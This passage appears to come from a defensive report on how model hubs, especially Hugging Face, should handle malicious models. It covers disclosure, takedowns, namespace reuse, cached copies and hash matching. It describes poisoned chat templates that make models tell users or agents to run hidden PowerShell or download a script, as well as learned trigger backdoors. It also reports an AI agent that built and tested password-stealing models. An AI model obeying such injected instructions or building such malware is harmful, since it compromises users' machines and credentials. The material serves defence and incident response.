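Sometimes the hub is also the attacker's host. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, whose operator stored both malware and stolen data on Hugging Face. The stolen data was in private datasets, which outsiders cannot open. In such a case the hub may be the only party able to work out whose data the attacker took, so it should examine the datasets before deleting them.

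In a similar case in November 2026, JFrog found a Hugging Face account publishing fake models that stole passwords and access keys and saved them to the attacker's repository on the hub. Five hours after the first model appeared, the account had changed its name and published another. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says that Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and that JFrog found no data from real victims. The name change is a good reason to report the account as well as the model.

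An impersonated company can't remove the fake, but it can put a warning on its genuine page, where people looking for the model are likely to see it. OpenAI could have done this for Privacy Filter. It may also have been able to reach Hugging Face's staff faster than an unknown researcher could. If the attacker has poisoned a template or altered weights, the original developer can supply clean files for comparison.

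Other hubs need their own reports. After Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün had found, a copy was still available on Ollama, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

Makers of derived models need to hear about a learned trigger because their own models may have inherited it. Hidden code is less likely to pass into a derived model, but the makers probably loaded the original and may have had their passwords stolen. An attacker who also stole the keys they use to upload to the hub can tamper with everything else they have published. So for hidden code, the finder should tell them to check their computers and accounts before their models.

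Antivirus companies can reach people who never read an advisory. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, so a new ClamAV signature could help the hub catch further copies as well as protect individual computers. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that one unsafe file is enough to put a warning on a repository. The hub also sends files to VirusTotal, which checks them with many antivirus programs. In a separate investigation, HiddenLayer noted that VirusTotal subscribers could still get the files Hugging Face had sent there, so other researchers can check a finding after the repository has gone.

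Signatures have limits, though. The seven repositories in the privacy-filter case contained at least two versions of the loading script with different hashes, and the attacker kept making small changes to a later stage of the malware. A signature that matched only one exact file would have missed the others. The malware also configured Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore it.

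A national cyber agency can pass a warning to companies and public bodies, and may get an answer from a foreign hosting company that has ignored a researcher's email. The agency's help is most useful when many organisations have the model or the server stays online. Some victims and companies may also have a legal duty to report an incident, separate from the finder's decision about whom to ask for help.

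### Whether to tell the account owner

A finder should not warn a hostile uploader before the hub has acted. A warned uploader could replace the files, move to another account, or use stolen passwords before their owners change them.

The owner may be innocent, however. If an established developer with years of clean uploads suddenly publishes a malicious file, somebody may have hijacked the account. The developer needs to know straight away, because the intruder may still have the access key and could upload the file again after the hub removes it, or tamper with the developer's other models. The finder should tell the hub and the developer at the same time, and should contact the developer outside the hub, for example through the company's website, because an intruder with write access could hide a message in the repository's discussions.

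Hijacking is plausible because developers often leave keys where anyone can find them. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate. These apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, let people use a model through a web page without downloading it. The researchers found 3,418 different keys and tokens exposed in 4,846 apps. One was an access token for Replicate's official Hugging Face account, which appeared in an official Replicate app and 76 others. If a token like that allows uploads, anyone who finds it can publish a model under Replicate's name.

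Gu and colleagues reported suspected attackers' apps to the platforms, but told honest developers directly about mistakes such as leaving a password in the code. They reported 27 apps with backdoors or other malicious behaviour, and this had led to eight removals by the time they wrote the paper. They contacted Microsoft, IBM and Replicate through the security teams' own channels, and emailed other developers. In all they sent 643 disclosure emails.

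Some developers gave no email address, so the researchers asked for one in those apps' public discussions and sent the details only after the developer replied. *Requesting Contact*, a Hugging Face post by an account called AnonySecResearcher, shows what such a message can look like. It asks to discuss a security matter privately and gives no technical details. This keeps the flaw from other readers, but an anonymous request to write to a Gmail address also looks like a scam. A researcher who signs with a real name and institution will probably get more replies.

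They also did not tell the developers about flaws in the platforms themselves, such as logs that any visitor could read. These flaws had made several leaks worse, and the platforms had not yet fixed them all. Telling hundreds of developers would have made it more likely that an attacker heard of them.

Eight removals out of 27 is about 30%. The paper's list of the apps marks ten as deleted by 14 January 2026, perhaps because it includes deletions by developers. On either count most of the apps remained, and the researchers don't explain why. Perhaps the platforms disagreed with the researchers about some of them, or judged them less urgent because an app normally runs on the platform's own servers. The low rate may not apply to downloadable models, since Hugging Face removed lqc_model within two days and Open-OSS/privacy-filter in less than a day.

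Some owners are neither attackers nor victims of a hijacking. One of the remaining apps, edwagbb/code, contained a single line that ran any code sent to it over the web. Another, AZLABS/code, was a copy made by a different account, which the researchers think spread the backdoor unintentionally. The hub should block a copy like this just as it blocks the original, but the copy's owner deserves an explanation and a warning to check any computer on which they ran it.

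### Publishing before the model is gone

Researchers often wait for the takedown before they publish. ReversingLabs did so with the two "nullifAI" models. It reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, according to CyberScoop, and published its findings in February. Waiting avoids warning the attacker or sending curious people to a page where they can still download malware. It also lets the hub catch a mistake before the accusation becomes public. If the hub acts within a day or two, the delay does fairly little harm.

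The main reason to publish sooner is to warn people who already have the model. A takedown doesn't help them, and if the hidden code has stolen their passwords, each hour of delay gives the thief more time to use those passwords. Stolen browser cookies are especially urgent because they can let a thief into an account without its password or a second login step. An early warning may also deter some new downloaders. Open-OSS/privacy-filter recorded about 13,600 downloads an hour. If only 1% of those were real people, a 12-hour delay would have exposed more than 1,600 of them.

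HiddenLayer's decision to publish early looks right. It had already told the hub, and the evidence was strong because anyone could read the malicious script. The repository already topped the trending list, so publicity could hardly have drawn much more attention to it. The first advisory was only a few paragraphs long, and HiddenLayer added the detailed analysis after the removal. Düzgün's findings also came out while the models were still online, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

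Learned triggers call for more caution, because the evidence is often less certain and there are usually no stolen passwords that users need to change quickly. Publishing the trigger phrase would also let anyone use it against systems that still run the model, as some will long after the takedown. But people who have built on the model need the phrase to test their own versions. The finder could first publish the model's name and file hashes, and give the phrase privately to the hub and to known makers of derived models. If there are too many makers to contact, the finder will probably have to publish the phrase eventually, preferably after they have had some time to switch to another model.

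Someone who finds hidden code in a model could email the hub and the attacker's hosting companies at the same time, then publish a short warning as soon as the hub removes the model. If the hub hasn't acted after a day, the finder should publish the warning anyway, or sooner if the model is spreading as fast as Open-OSS/privacy-filter was. A deadline is needed because a hub may never act, as the results for the 27 apps suggest.

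## What the hub takes down

Once a hub accepts that a model is malicious, it can put a warning on one file, disable the repository, or close the account and remove everything under it. Some of these measures do not stop a program from downloading the model by name.

### What Hugging Face's rules allow

Hugging Face's Content Policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Such content is "subject to immediate action".

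A learned trigger fits this wording less well. A model that gives false answers after a secret phrase contains no malicious code and may not give anyone access to a computer. Hugging Face could still remove it, because another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, lets the company act on types of content the policy does not list. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) give the company broader power to remove content it has a concern about, at its sole discretion. The hub can therefore block a suspicious model without waiting for proof.

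The policy also lists what the company may do after it reviews a report. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the list: ask the user for changes, "unrank" the content, tag it as unsuitable for all audiences, remove or disable it, restrict interactions, and suspend or terminate the account. The list doesn't include warning people who have already downloaded the content, and Hugging Face's moderation page doesn't mention it either. The list is not exhaustive, so the company could still warn them, but it hasn't promised to. Under the terms of service, people download at their own risk, and the company limits its liability to $50 for a free service, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence.

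An uploader who thinks Hugging Face has made a mistake can email legal@huggingface.co with arguments and evidence. The company promises to review the complaint and respond, but its policy sets no deadline. Users in the European Union who are unhappy with the response can go to a certified out-of-court settlement body, according to ConductAtlas. If a false alarm takes a developer's popular model offline, even a correct decision may come too late to prevent most of the damage.

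Hugging Face's general approach used to be quite hands-off. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it said it would encourage users and repository authors to settle conflicts between themselves, "intervening only when necessary". Like public flagging, that approach does not suit malware.

The rules may change under a new owner. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion, and promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer. He also said that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, as Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reported. When ConductAtlas last captured the hub's content policy, on 21 October, the policy was still dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no changes.

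The ban on content that generates malicious code also applies to models that help their users attack other people, but Hugging Face's enforcement looks uneven. In early October 2026 it removed a version of the language model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that other models marketed for the same purpose were still available, and the company did not explain the difference. These models call for a different response than malware does. Someone who downloads an attack tool on purpose gets what the page offers, so they don't need to be warned or to clean an infected computer.

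A repository can belong to both groups, though. The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November were all "uncensored", meaning somebody had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

### From a warning to a closed account

The measures differ most in how they affect automated downloads, which is how many people get their models.

| Measure | Someone who visits the page | A program that downloads by name |
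|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Sees a warning, and can still get the file | Gets the file as usual |
| Lower ranking | Is less likely to come across the page | Gets the file as usual |
| Disabled repository | Cannot get the files | Fails with an error |
| Deleted repository | Sees a "not found" page | Fails with a "not found" error |
| Suspended account | May still reach the repositories | May still get the files |

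Hugging Face reruns its antivirus scan each time somebody changes a repository and displays any warning automatically. The site also shows results from outside scanners, including JFrog's (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal added its results in October 2025, with a link from each flagged file to a public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

None of these labels appears to block a download. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation on malware scanning still mentioned only a message, and gave a public repository with a flagged file as an example. A file with no label is not necessarily clean, because according to the documentation it might be waiting for a scan, or the scan might have failed.

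Scanners raise so many false alarms that it makes sense not to block files automatically. But a label on a web page doesn't warn somebody who loads the model with a line of code. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by showing the same warning in its download software and asking the user to confirm before it fetches a flagged file.

Labels can also disappear too easily. The documentation advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". But the repository keeps its earlier versions, so a program that requests one of them can probably still download the file.

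ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) reports that the August 2026 text of the policy includes unranking, which presumably makes a repository less prominent in searches and lists. This would do little about an obscure model, but it could have helped with Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which was at the top of the trending list when HiddenLayer found it. Taking a suspicious new repository off that list does its owner very little harm, so the hub could do it within minutes and then decide whether to disable the repository.

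Hugging Face sometimes starts by asking the owner for changes. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion about a Space that stored unsuitable material from its users, a staff member posting as no-mad asked the owner to add safeguards and warned that the company might otherwise have to act. In another case, no-mad took a Space offline after a private report. The owner could still open and edit it, and only had to fix the problem and reply to get it restored. This is considerate to an honest owner, but with malware it would let the attacker replace the files and destroy evidence, so the hub should remove the owner's access when it disables a malicious repository.

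Disabling a repository has two advantages over deleting it: the hub can reverse the decision and can explain it. A program that requests a deleted repository gets a "not found" error, the same one it would get if the name were mistyped or the repository had been made private. If a company's server reloads a model every night and the job fails with that error, the engineer has no reason to suspect malware, and the obvious fix is to switch to another copy of the same model. If the error said that Hugging Face had disabled the model for stealing passwords, the engineer would know to check whether the server had been compromised.

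Suspending an account does not necessarily remove its models. In its terms of service, Hugging Face promises only reasonable efforts to delete the contents of a cancelled account within 90 days. In a forum thread called *Need Help*, someone told a user with a locked account that some of the user's public pages still seemed to be reachable. One forum reply is weak evidence of the company's practice, and Hugging Face could treat malware more strictly. Still, it is safer to disable every repository before dealing with the account.

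### Attackers with many repositories

Removing one repository achieves little if the attacker has others, as in the privacy-filter case. Two campaigns in autumn 2026 involved even more repositories.

The first is the password-stealing campaign that JFrog discovered on 24 November. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the models. ThreatRoundup identifies the agent as ARTEX, which is made for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

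The agent's first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, contained a password-stealing program in place of its weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how loading software would handle them. Its second model, mistral-7b-utterance, had no weight files at all, so a scanner that looks for malicious pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

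Of the attacker's 13 repositories, two were fake models, nine were tests, and two, loot and lootrepo, were apparently for stolen data. Hugging Face's same-day takedown covered all 13. If it had removed only the fake models, the attacker would have kept the storage and the test results.

In this case the hub could also have protected people who already had the files. The malicious code sent stolen passwords through Hugging Face's normal upload system, using an access token written into the code. A downloaded copy could keep sending passwords for as long as that token worked and the attacker's repository accepted new files, so revoking the token would have stopped every copy from sending them. ThreatRoundup doesn't report whether Hugging Face did this. Disabling the repositories may not have been enough, since the owner of the Space that no-mad took offline could still change it.

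The account changed its name from hfusr5488184 to akashdutta1030 but kept the same internal ID. Investigators should include that ID in their reports, because a hub that searches only for the old name could miss what the attacker publishes next.

The second campaign began in September and was harder to stop. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If a user allowed a repository's custom code to run, the malware started before any model loaded.

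The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a normal system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

Pluto Security discovered the first group because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared on Hugging Face. The attacker later added a version that could escape its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run models, and take over the server. By the time Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account, htt0118, was still available.

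By 28 October qwen2-tiny had 28,412 recorded downloads, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 18 cents per download of qwen2-tiny. This suggests most downloads did not lead to a machine mining for long. The researchers saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

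Closing the accounts seems to have delayed this attacker by only a few days. New accounts are easy to create, so the hub also needs to search for whatever the attacker reuses. Hugging Face could search its stored files for the same script, server address or cryptocurrency wallet. Attackers can easily reword a script, but they still have to collect the money or stolen data somewhere. The seven repositories in the privacy-filter case, for example, shared a web page. Searching for such links repeatedly for a few weeks after each takedown would have a good chance of catching the next group of repositories early.

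### Who gets the old name

Deleting an account can create a new risk, because someone else may be able to take its name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. Unit 42 calls the resulting attack Model Namespace Reuse.

The researchers illustrate the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images. Clinics use software that loads the model by its full name, DentalAI/toothfAIry. The company deletes its account, and the software stops working because Hugging Face can no longer find the model. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The clinics' software starts working again, but it now downloads the attacker's files.

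A transfer is more dangerous because no failed download alerts users to the change. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the clinics don't need to change anything. If DentalAI then deletes its empty account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect ends and the clinics get the attacker's model instead.

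Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified after their authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the container running the model. They did the same with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the system that ran the model there. They removed the malicious code after each test.

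The same weakness affected Kaggle, which offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, including several whose original names were free to register. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to such names. Some references were easy to overlook, such as a default model used when the user doesn't choose one.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and stops customers from deploying them. This helps, but if Google checks only whether the account exists, an attacker who registers the name between two checks could avoid detection. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote that the core problem remained.

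This matters for takedowns as well as for abandoned accounts. If Hugging Face deletes a malicious account and releases its name, the attacker can register the name again. Programs that still request the malicious model, perhaps on the computers of people who never saw a warning, would then receive the attacker's new files. Suspending the account instead prevents this as long as the account keeps its name.

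Hugging Face could solve most of the problem by permanently reserving the name of any account that has published a model. Anyone who wanted an abandoned name would have to choose another, which is a minor inconvenience. The company could make an exception for an original owner who proves their identity. It should also keep redirecting requests for transferred models after the old account is gone.

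Unit 42 recommends that users specify the exact version of a model, using the long identifier that Hugging Face gives to each change. An attacker can copy a model's name but cannot in practice produce different files with the same identifier, so the download would fail. Unit 42 also suggests that companies keep their own checked copies and search their code for references to accounts that no longer exist. This is good advice, but it protects only the projects that follow it. A reservation rule would protect all of the thousands of projects at risk, including the many that probably don't know they depend on an abandoned name.

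### How other platforms handle removals

ModelScope's removal of the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models suggests that it will act against malware when somebody complains, much as Hugging Face does. Civitai, a hub mainly for image-generating models, acted more slowly when it banned previously allowed models depicting real people in May 2025, giving uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. 404 Media reported that users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

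Advance notice was fair to people who had followed the old rules, but a hub should give none to a malware author.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, publishes more detailed malware rules than Hugging Face does. It bans using the site to deliver malware but allows people to publish malicious code for research. If attackers start using a research project in a widespread attack, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by making people log in first. It disables or removes the project only as a last resort. It tries to contact the owner, keeps the restriction temporary where possible, and offers an appeal. The appeal process also covers decisions not to act, according to GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement*. A similar process on model hubs would help researchers such as Gu and colleagues, whose reports of malicious apps mostly did not lead to removal.

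GitHub does not treat the npm registry as a place for research, because people mainly use it to install and run code. People use a model hub both for research and to install and run code. Deleting all the demonstrations that researchers upload would make it harder to test scanners, but leaving them available to everyone puts careless users and automated systems at risk.

Requiring a login would be a reasonable compromise for models that only demonstrate an attack. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require visitors to log in and accept conditions before downloading a model's files. It could impose the same requirement on these demonstrations, with a clear statement of what the code does. Researchers could still get the files, but anonymous automated downloads would fail. Hugging Face should block real malware completely, because some people would accept the conditions without reading them.

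### What the hub should keep

A takedown should stop downloads without destroying the information that victims and investigators need. Above all, the hub should keep a complete copy of the files, including every earlier version. Only subscribers can access the copies that HiddenLayer found on VirusTotal, so the hub could share its own copy with researchers who can explain why they need it.

A removed repository's old address should show a notice explaining why it was removed. The notice should give the account and repository names, the dates when the malicious files were available, the type of attack, and the hash of each harmful file. Programs that request the model should receive a short version of the notice instead of a generic error.

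Hugging Face already has a precedent for this kind of public record, since it publishes the takedown notices it receives in a public repository on its own site. Companies could automatically check their stored files against a similar list of malicious models. If the hub removed a model because of a false alarm, it could correct the entry and note when it restored the model.

The record needs to cover each version separately, because downloaders may have received different files. Two of the GGUF models that Düzgün found had a Windows program hidden after the weights. On 26 November their uploader changed the chat template so that the model's replies began with a command to extract and run the program. Anyone who downloaded the models before then has the hidden program but not the instruction that starts it, according to ThreatRoundup. They probably only need to delete the file. Anyone who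 downloaded the later version and used it with an agent that can run commands needs to examine the whole computer.

Hashes will not identify derived models, which may still contain a learned trigger or the poisoned template. Many models on Hugging Face name the model they derive from, so the hub could add those derived models to the notice and ask their makers to check them.

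## Copies that survive a takedown

By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün had found three days earlier. Ollama still offered one of the files, and everyone who had downloaded the models still had them. Copies can also remain in cloud catalogues, packaged software and derived models, and searching by file hash will find only some of them.

### The Mir2k and timdedid models

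Düzgün's scan on 26 November covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings, reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories, containing 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading that much over a one-gigabit connection would take nearly eight months. Düzgün fetched only the beginning and end of the files, where a poisoned template or extra bytes would be, and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual check then removed test files and research samples, leaving five malicious models, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories.

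Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program called ollie hidden after the weights. The chat templates were clean at first, so the models behaved normally. On 26 November the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart according to Faisal. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Loading the model was not enough to infect a computer, but anyone who ran that line would extract ollie from the model file and start it.

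Ollie gives its operator remote control of the computer. Its other functions include stealing passwords saved in browsers, recording keystrokes and mining cryptocurrency while the computer is idle (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). Antivirus programs raised no alert on the files. Hugging Face's virus scan probably skipped the larger one, because it covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

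Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. The account's owner may have planned to fill them when the real models came out. Faisal found no public models under either attacker's account after the takedown, so these repositories seem to be gone too.

The other three malicious models came from an account called timdedid. They were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, uploaded on 21 and 22 November and aimed at security professionals. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker had put it on a hacked WordPress site. The site's owner could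 stop the attack in every copy of the three models, including those on users' disks, by deleting the script, as long as the attacker couldn't put it back.

The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan and 2,428 a day later. Of those, 1,946 were for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three from timdedid. Faisal quotes a check on 28 November that put the total at 2,807, which would mean almost 400 more downloads after Düzgün's count. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but as Cornelißen points out, these are downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers ollie infected.

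### What early downloaders have

Probably a large share of the people who downloaded a Mir2k model did so before 26 November, and so have ollie without the command that starts it. Combined downloads of all five models rose by 926 between the scan and the next day's count. Even if all of those were Mir2k downloads, at least 1,020 of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads came before the scan. Some of those may still include a changed template, because the scan and the changes happened on the same day.

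An early copy does nothing by itself, but it isn't safe to keep. The second version of the command searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file and extracted the program from the end of it. If someone with an early copy at home sees the command in a reply from a newer copy at work and tries it at home, it could start the program hidden in the early copy.

Automatic updates are more likely to cause trouble. A script that requests a model by name normally gets the current version, so a team could have tested a Mir2k model on 24 November, found that it worked well, and received the changed template three days later without doing anything. Cornelißen advises people to record the exact version and file hash they have checked, and to check every new version. This would have kept the changed template out, but the version the team approved would still have contained ollie.

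The delay also complicates any warning. A GGUF file includes its chat template, so each change to the template produced a file with a new hash. After two changes, each Mir2k model had at least three versions. A warning that lists only the last hash would miss everyone who downloaded an earlier version.

### Files in the local cache

Hugging Face's client, the software that Transformers uses to fetch files, keeps them in a cache on the user's disk. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a release before version 1.0, shows how this works. Each repository has its own folder, with three folders inside it:

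- `blobs` holds the files themselves, each stored under a hash instead of its usual name.
- `snapshots` has a folder for each version of the repository, with links from the usual file names to the files in `blobs`.
- `refs` records which version was the latest when the client last checked.

If a script names an exact version of a model and the file is already in the cache, the client uses it without contacting the hub. If the script gives only the model's name, the client checks the hub for the current version and downloads any file that has changed. When that request fails, the client uses the last version it downloaded, if it is still in the cache.

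According to a comment in the code, the request might fail because the computer is offline, the hub is down, or the hub cannot find the repository. The hub returns this last response for repositories it has deleted, so the client keeps loading deleted models from the cache. The comment does not mention disabled repositories, but the client handles failed requests in much the same way whatever the cause, so a disabled model very probably keeps loading too. The function that downloads whole repositories also looks for cached files when the hub returns an error, according to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*.

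The client returns the cached file without a warning, and the model loads as before. If the user chose a folder for the download, however, the client logs a warning that it could not access the hub to check for an update and is using the existing file, followed by the error from the failed request. A user who skips over the error could mistake this for a network problem.

A takedown therefore causes a visible failure mainly on machines that have no copy of the model, such as a cloud server that starts with an empty disk each night. The developer's laptop, which is more likely to have saved passwords on it, keeps loading its local copy without an error.

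Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes two settings that change this behaviour. One makes the client use only cached files, so it never contacts the hub and can't detect a takedown. The other forces a new download even if the file is in the cache, and the source code shows that the client then reports an error if the hub no longer provides the file. Looking at a suspect model's page in a browser is a safer check than forcing a download, which fetches the malicious file again if the hub still provides it.

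The cache makes exact copies easy to find. The client stores large files under their SHA-256 hash, so a user can search the disk for that name without opening any files. But if the user asks for a file in a particular folder and the cache already has it, the client copies it there, and deleting one copy leaves the other. Programs such as LM Studio and Ollama also store their own models, so searching only Hugging Face's cache is not enough.

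### Mirrors and re-uploads

People often copy models for good reasons. *GGUF / GGML model mirror*, a Hugging Face repository, holds exact copies of four models because the originals might be reorganised or deleted. Its owner advises visitors to use the originals where they can. Someone who copied a malicious model for the same reason would keep it available after the takedown and might never learn why the original disappeared.

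The surviving Ollama copy, qwen3-1.7b-cyber, was under the name timdedid, so the attacker probably uploaded it. On 29 November Cornelißen requested its manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes, without downloading the model. The SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face, and the page showed 173 downloads. This appears to be the latest published check. ThreatRoundup listed the copy on 2 December but did not say whether it was still available, so it is safest to assume that it is.

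Faisal had also found the copy online on 28 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. Ollama therefore left it up for at least a day after another hub had acted on the same file. Ollama could have found it easily, because its own manifest contained the hash. If hubs sent each other the hashes of files they remove for malware, each could search for exact copies automatically. A person would still need to review the matches before a takedown, since one hub's false alarm could otherwise lead every hub to remove a harmless model.

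### What a file hash can match

A SHA-256 hash is always 64 characters long, whether the file contains one word or a large model. A text file containing only "hello" has a hash that starts with 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the hash starts with 185f8db3. Nothing in the two hashes shows that the files are nearly the same. Renaming the file or moving it to another hub doesn't change the hash, because the hash depends only on the contents.

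One hash was therefore enough to identify all three timdedid models and the copy on Ollama. A single hash could not have linked the two Mir2k models to each other, or matched a Mir2k model as it was on 24 November with the same model three days later.

Any change to a model file changes its hash, so hash matching fails once somebody has fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model. It also fails if somebody only repackages the model, for example by converting it to another format or correcting a word in the description stored inside a GGUF file, and an attacker can defeat it by adding a single byte.

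Hashing the weights separately from the rest of the file would help with some of this. Two GGUF files with identical weights but different templates would then match, as would a copy with extra bytes at the end. A hub could publish both the file hash and the weights hash for each malicious model. It would need to describe the weights hash carefully, because if the attacker changed only the template, the weights are the original developer's and a search for their hash would also find every clean copy.

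### Cloud catalogues and container images

A cloud company's catalogue may store its own copy of a model or fetch it from the hub when a customer starts using it. Unit 42's experiments suggest that Google's and Microsoft's services fetched at least some models from Hugging Face, since registering a deleted account's name was enough to change what the services ran. If a catalogue fetches the model from the hub, disabling the original stops new deployments, but a server that has already loaded the model can keep running it. If the catalogue stores its own copy, only the cloud company can remove it.

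A container image packages a program with the other files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server. Some images include a model's weights, so a takedown has no effect on them, and they could still start the malicious model a year later without contacting the hub. Other images include only the model's name and download the weights when they start. After a takedown, these fail on a new server unless it can reach a cache that already holds the files.

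Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how far flagged models spread into other people's software. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Insights DB, a database from the security company Protect AI, had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find derived models and Spaces, which are public apps hosted on Hugging Face.

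| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

"Flagged" here means that a scanner considered a model unsafe or suspect, not that anyone proved it malicious. The flagged model that turned up most often in code, with 976 mentions in 350 code repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing its own software. JFrog judged more than 96% of the models it reviewed in 2025 to be false alarms. That review used a different set of flags, but most of the 16,977 are probably harmless as well. The table therefore does not count infected projects and is more useful as a measure of how far a model can spread before somebody removes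 it.

The text classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student, for example, had more than 655,000 downloads when Nguyen and colleagues studied it. Its name appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. The scanner flagged its pickle file, which may well be harmless. If the file turned out to contain malware, Hugging Face could disable the model immediately, but hundreds of projects would still refer to it and anyone with a cached copy could still run it.

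Most of the 185 packages are container images, but the number that contain a flagged model could be much lower. The researchers counted packages from code repositories that mention a flagged model, and a mention does not show that the weights are in the image. For example, Activepieces, an automation tool, refers to distilbert-student in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images built from that code. Those images might download the model only when a user asks for it. However, the search covered only public code, so it missed any images that companies build for their own use.

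Nguyen and colleagues also looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files that use the flagged models. None of the patterns included a check on where a model came from, and some of the code explicitly allowed a model's custom code to run. A changed file would probably go unnoticed in projects like these, as long as it loaded.

### Tracing derived models by their declared parent

Uploaders on Hugging Face can use the `base_model` tag to name the model theirs derives from. Nguyen and colleagues followed these tags to find the 419 derived models. About half came from four flagged models, including 100 from YOLO11, an image-recognition model. If popular malicious models followed the same pattern, a hub could find many derived models by starting with a few parents.

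The tags are quick to search, but uploaders write them, and a model without a tag will not appear in the results. Many people also name only the well-known original model and omit the steps between. For example, somebody might fine-tune a backdoored version of Qwen and list only Qwen as the parent. The new model would appear among Qwen's more than 150,000 declared descendants, with nothing to connect it to the backdoored version. Search results also exclude models that companies keep private or upload to other hubs.

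A derived model with no warning isn't necessarily clean. The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419, but it had not scanned most of those derived from distilbert-student. Only four of these 24 used the safetensors format. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the others may have inherited the original's pickle problem. This could happen if somebody copied the old file into the new repository, but fine-tuning normally saves the updated numbers in a new file, without any code hidden in the old one.

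### Comparing weights

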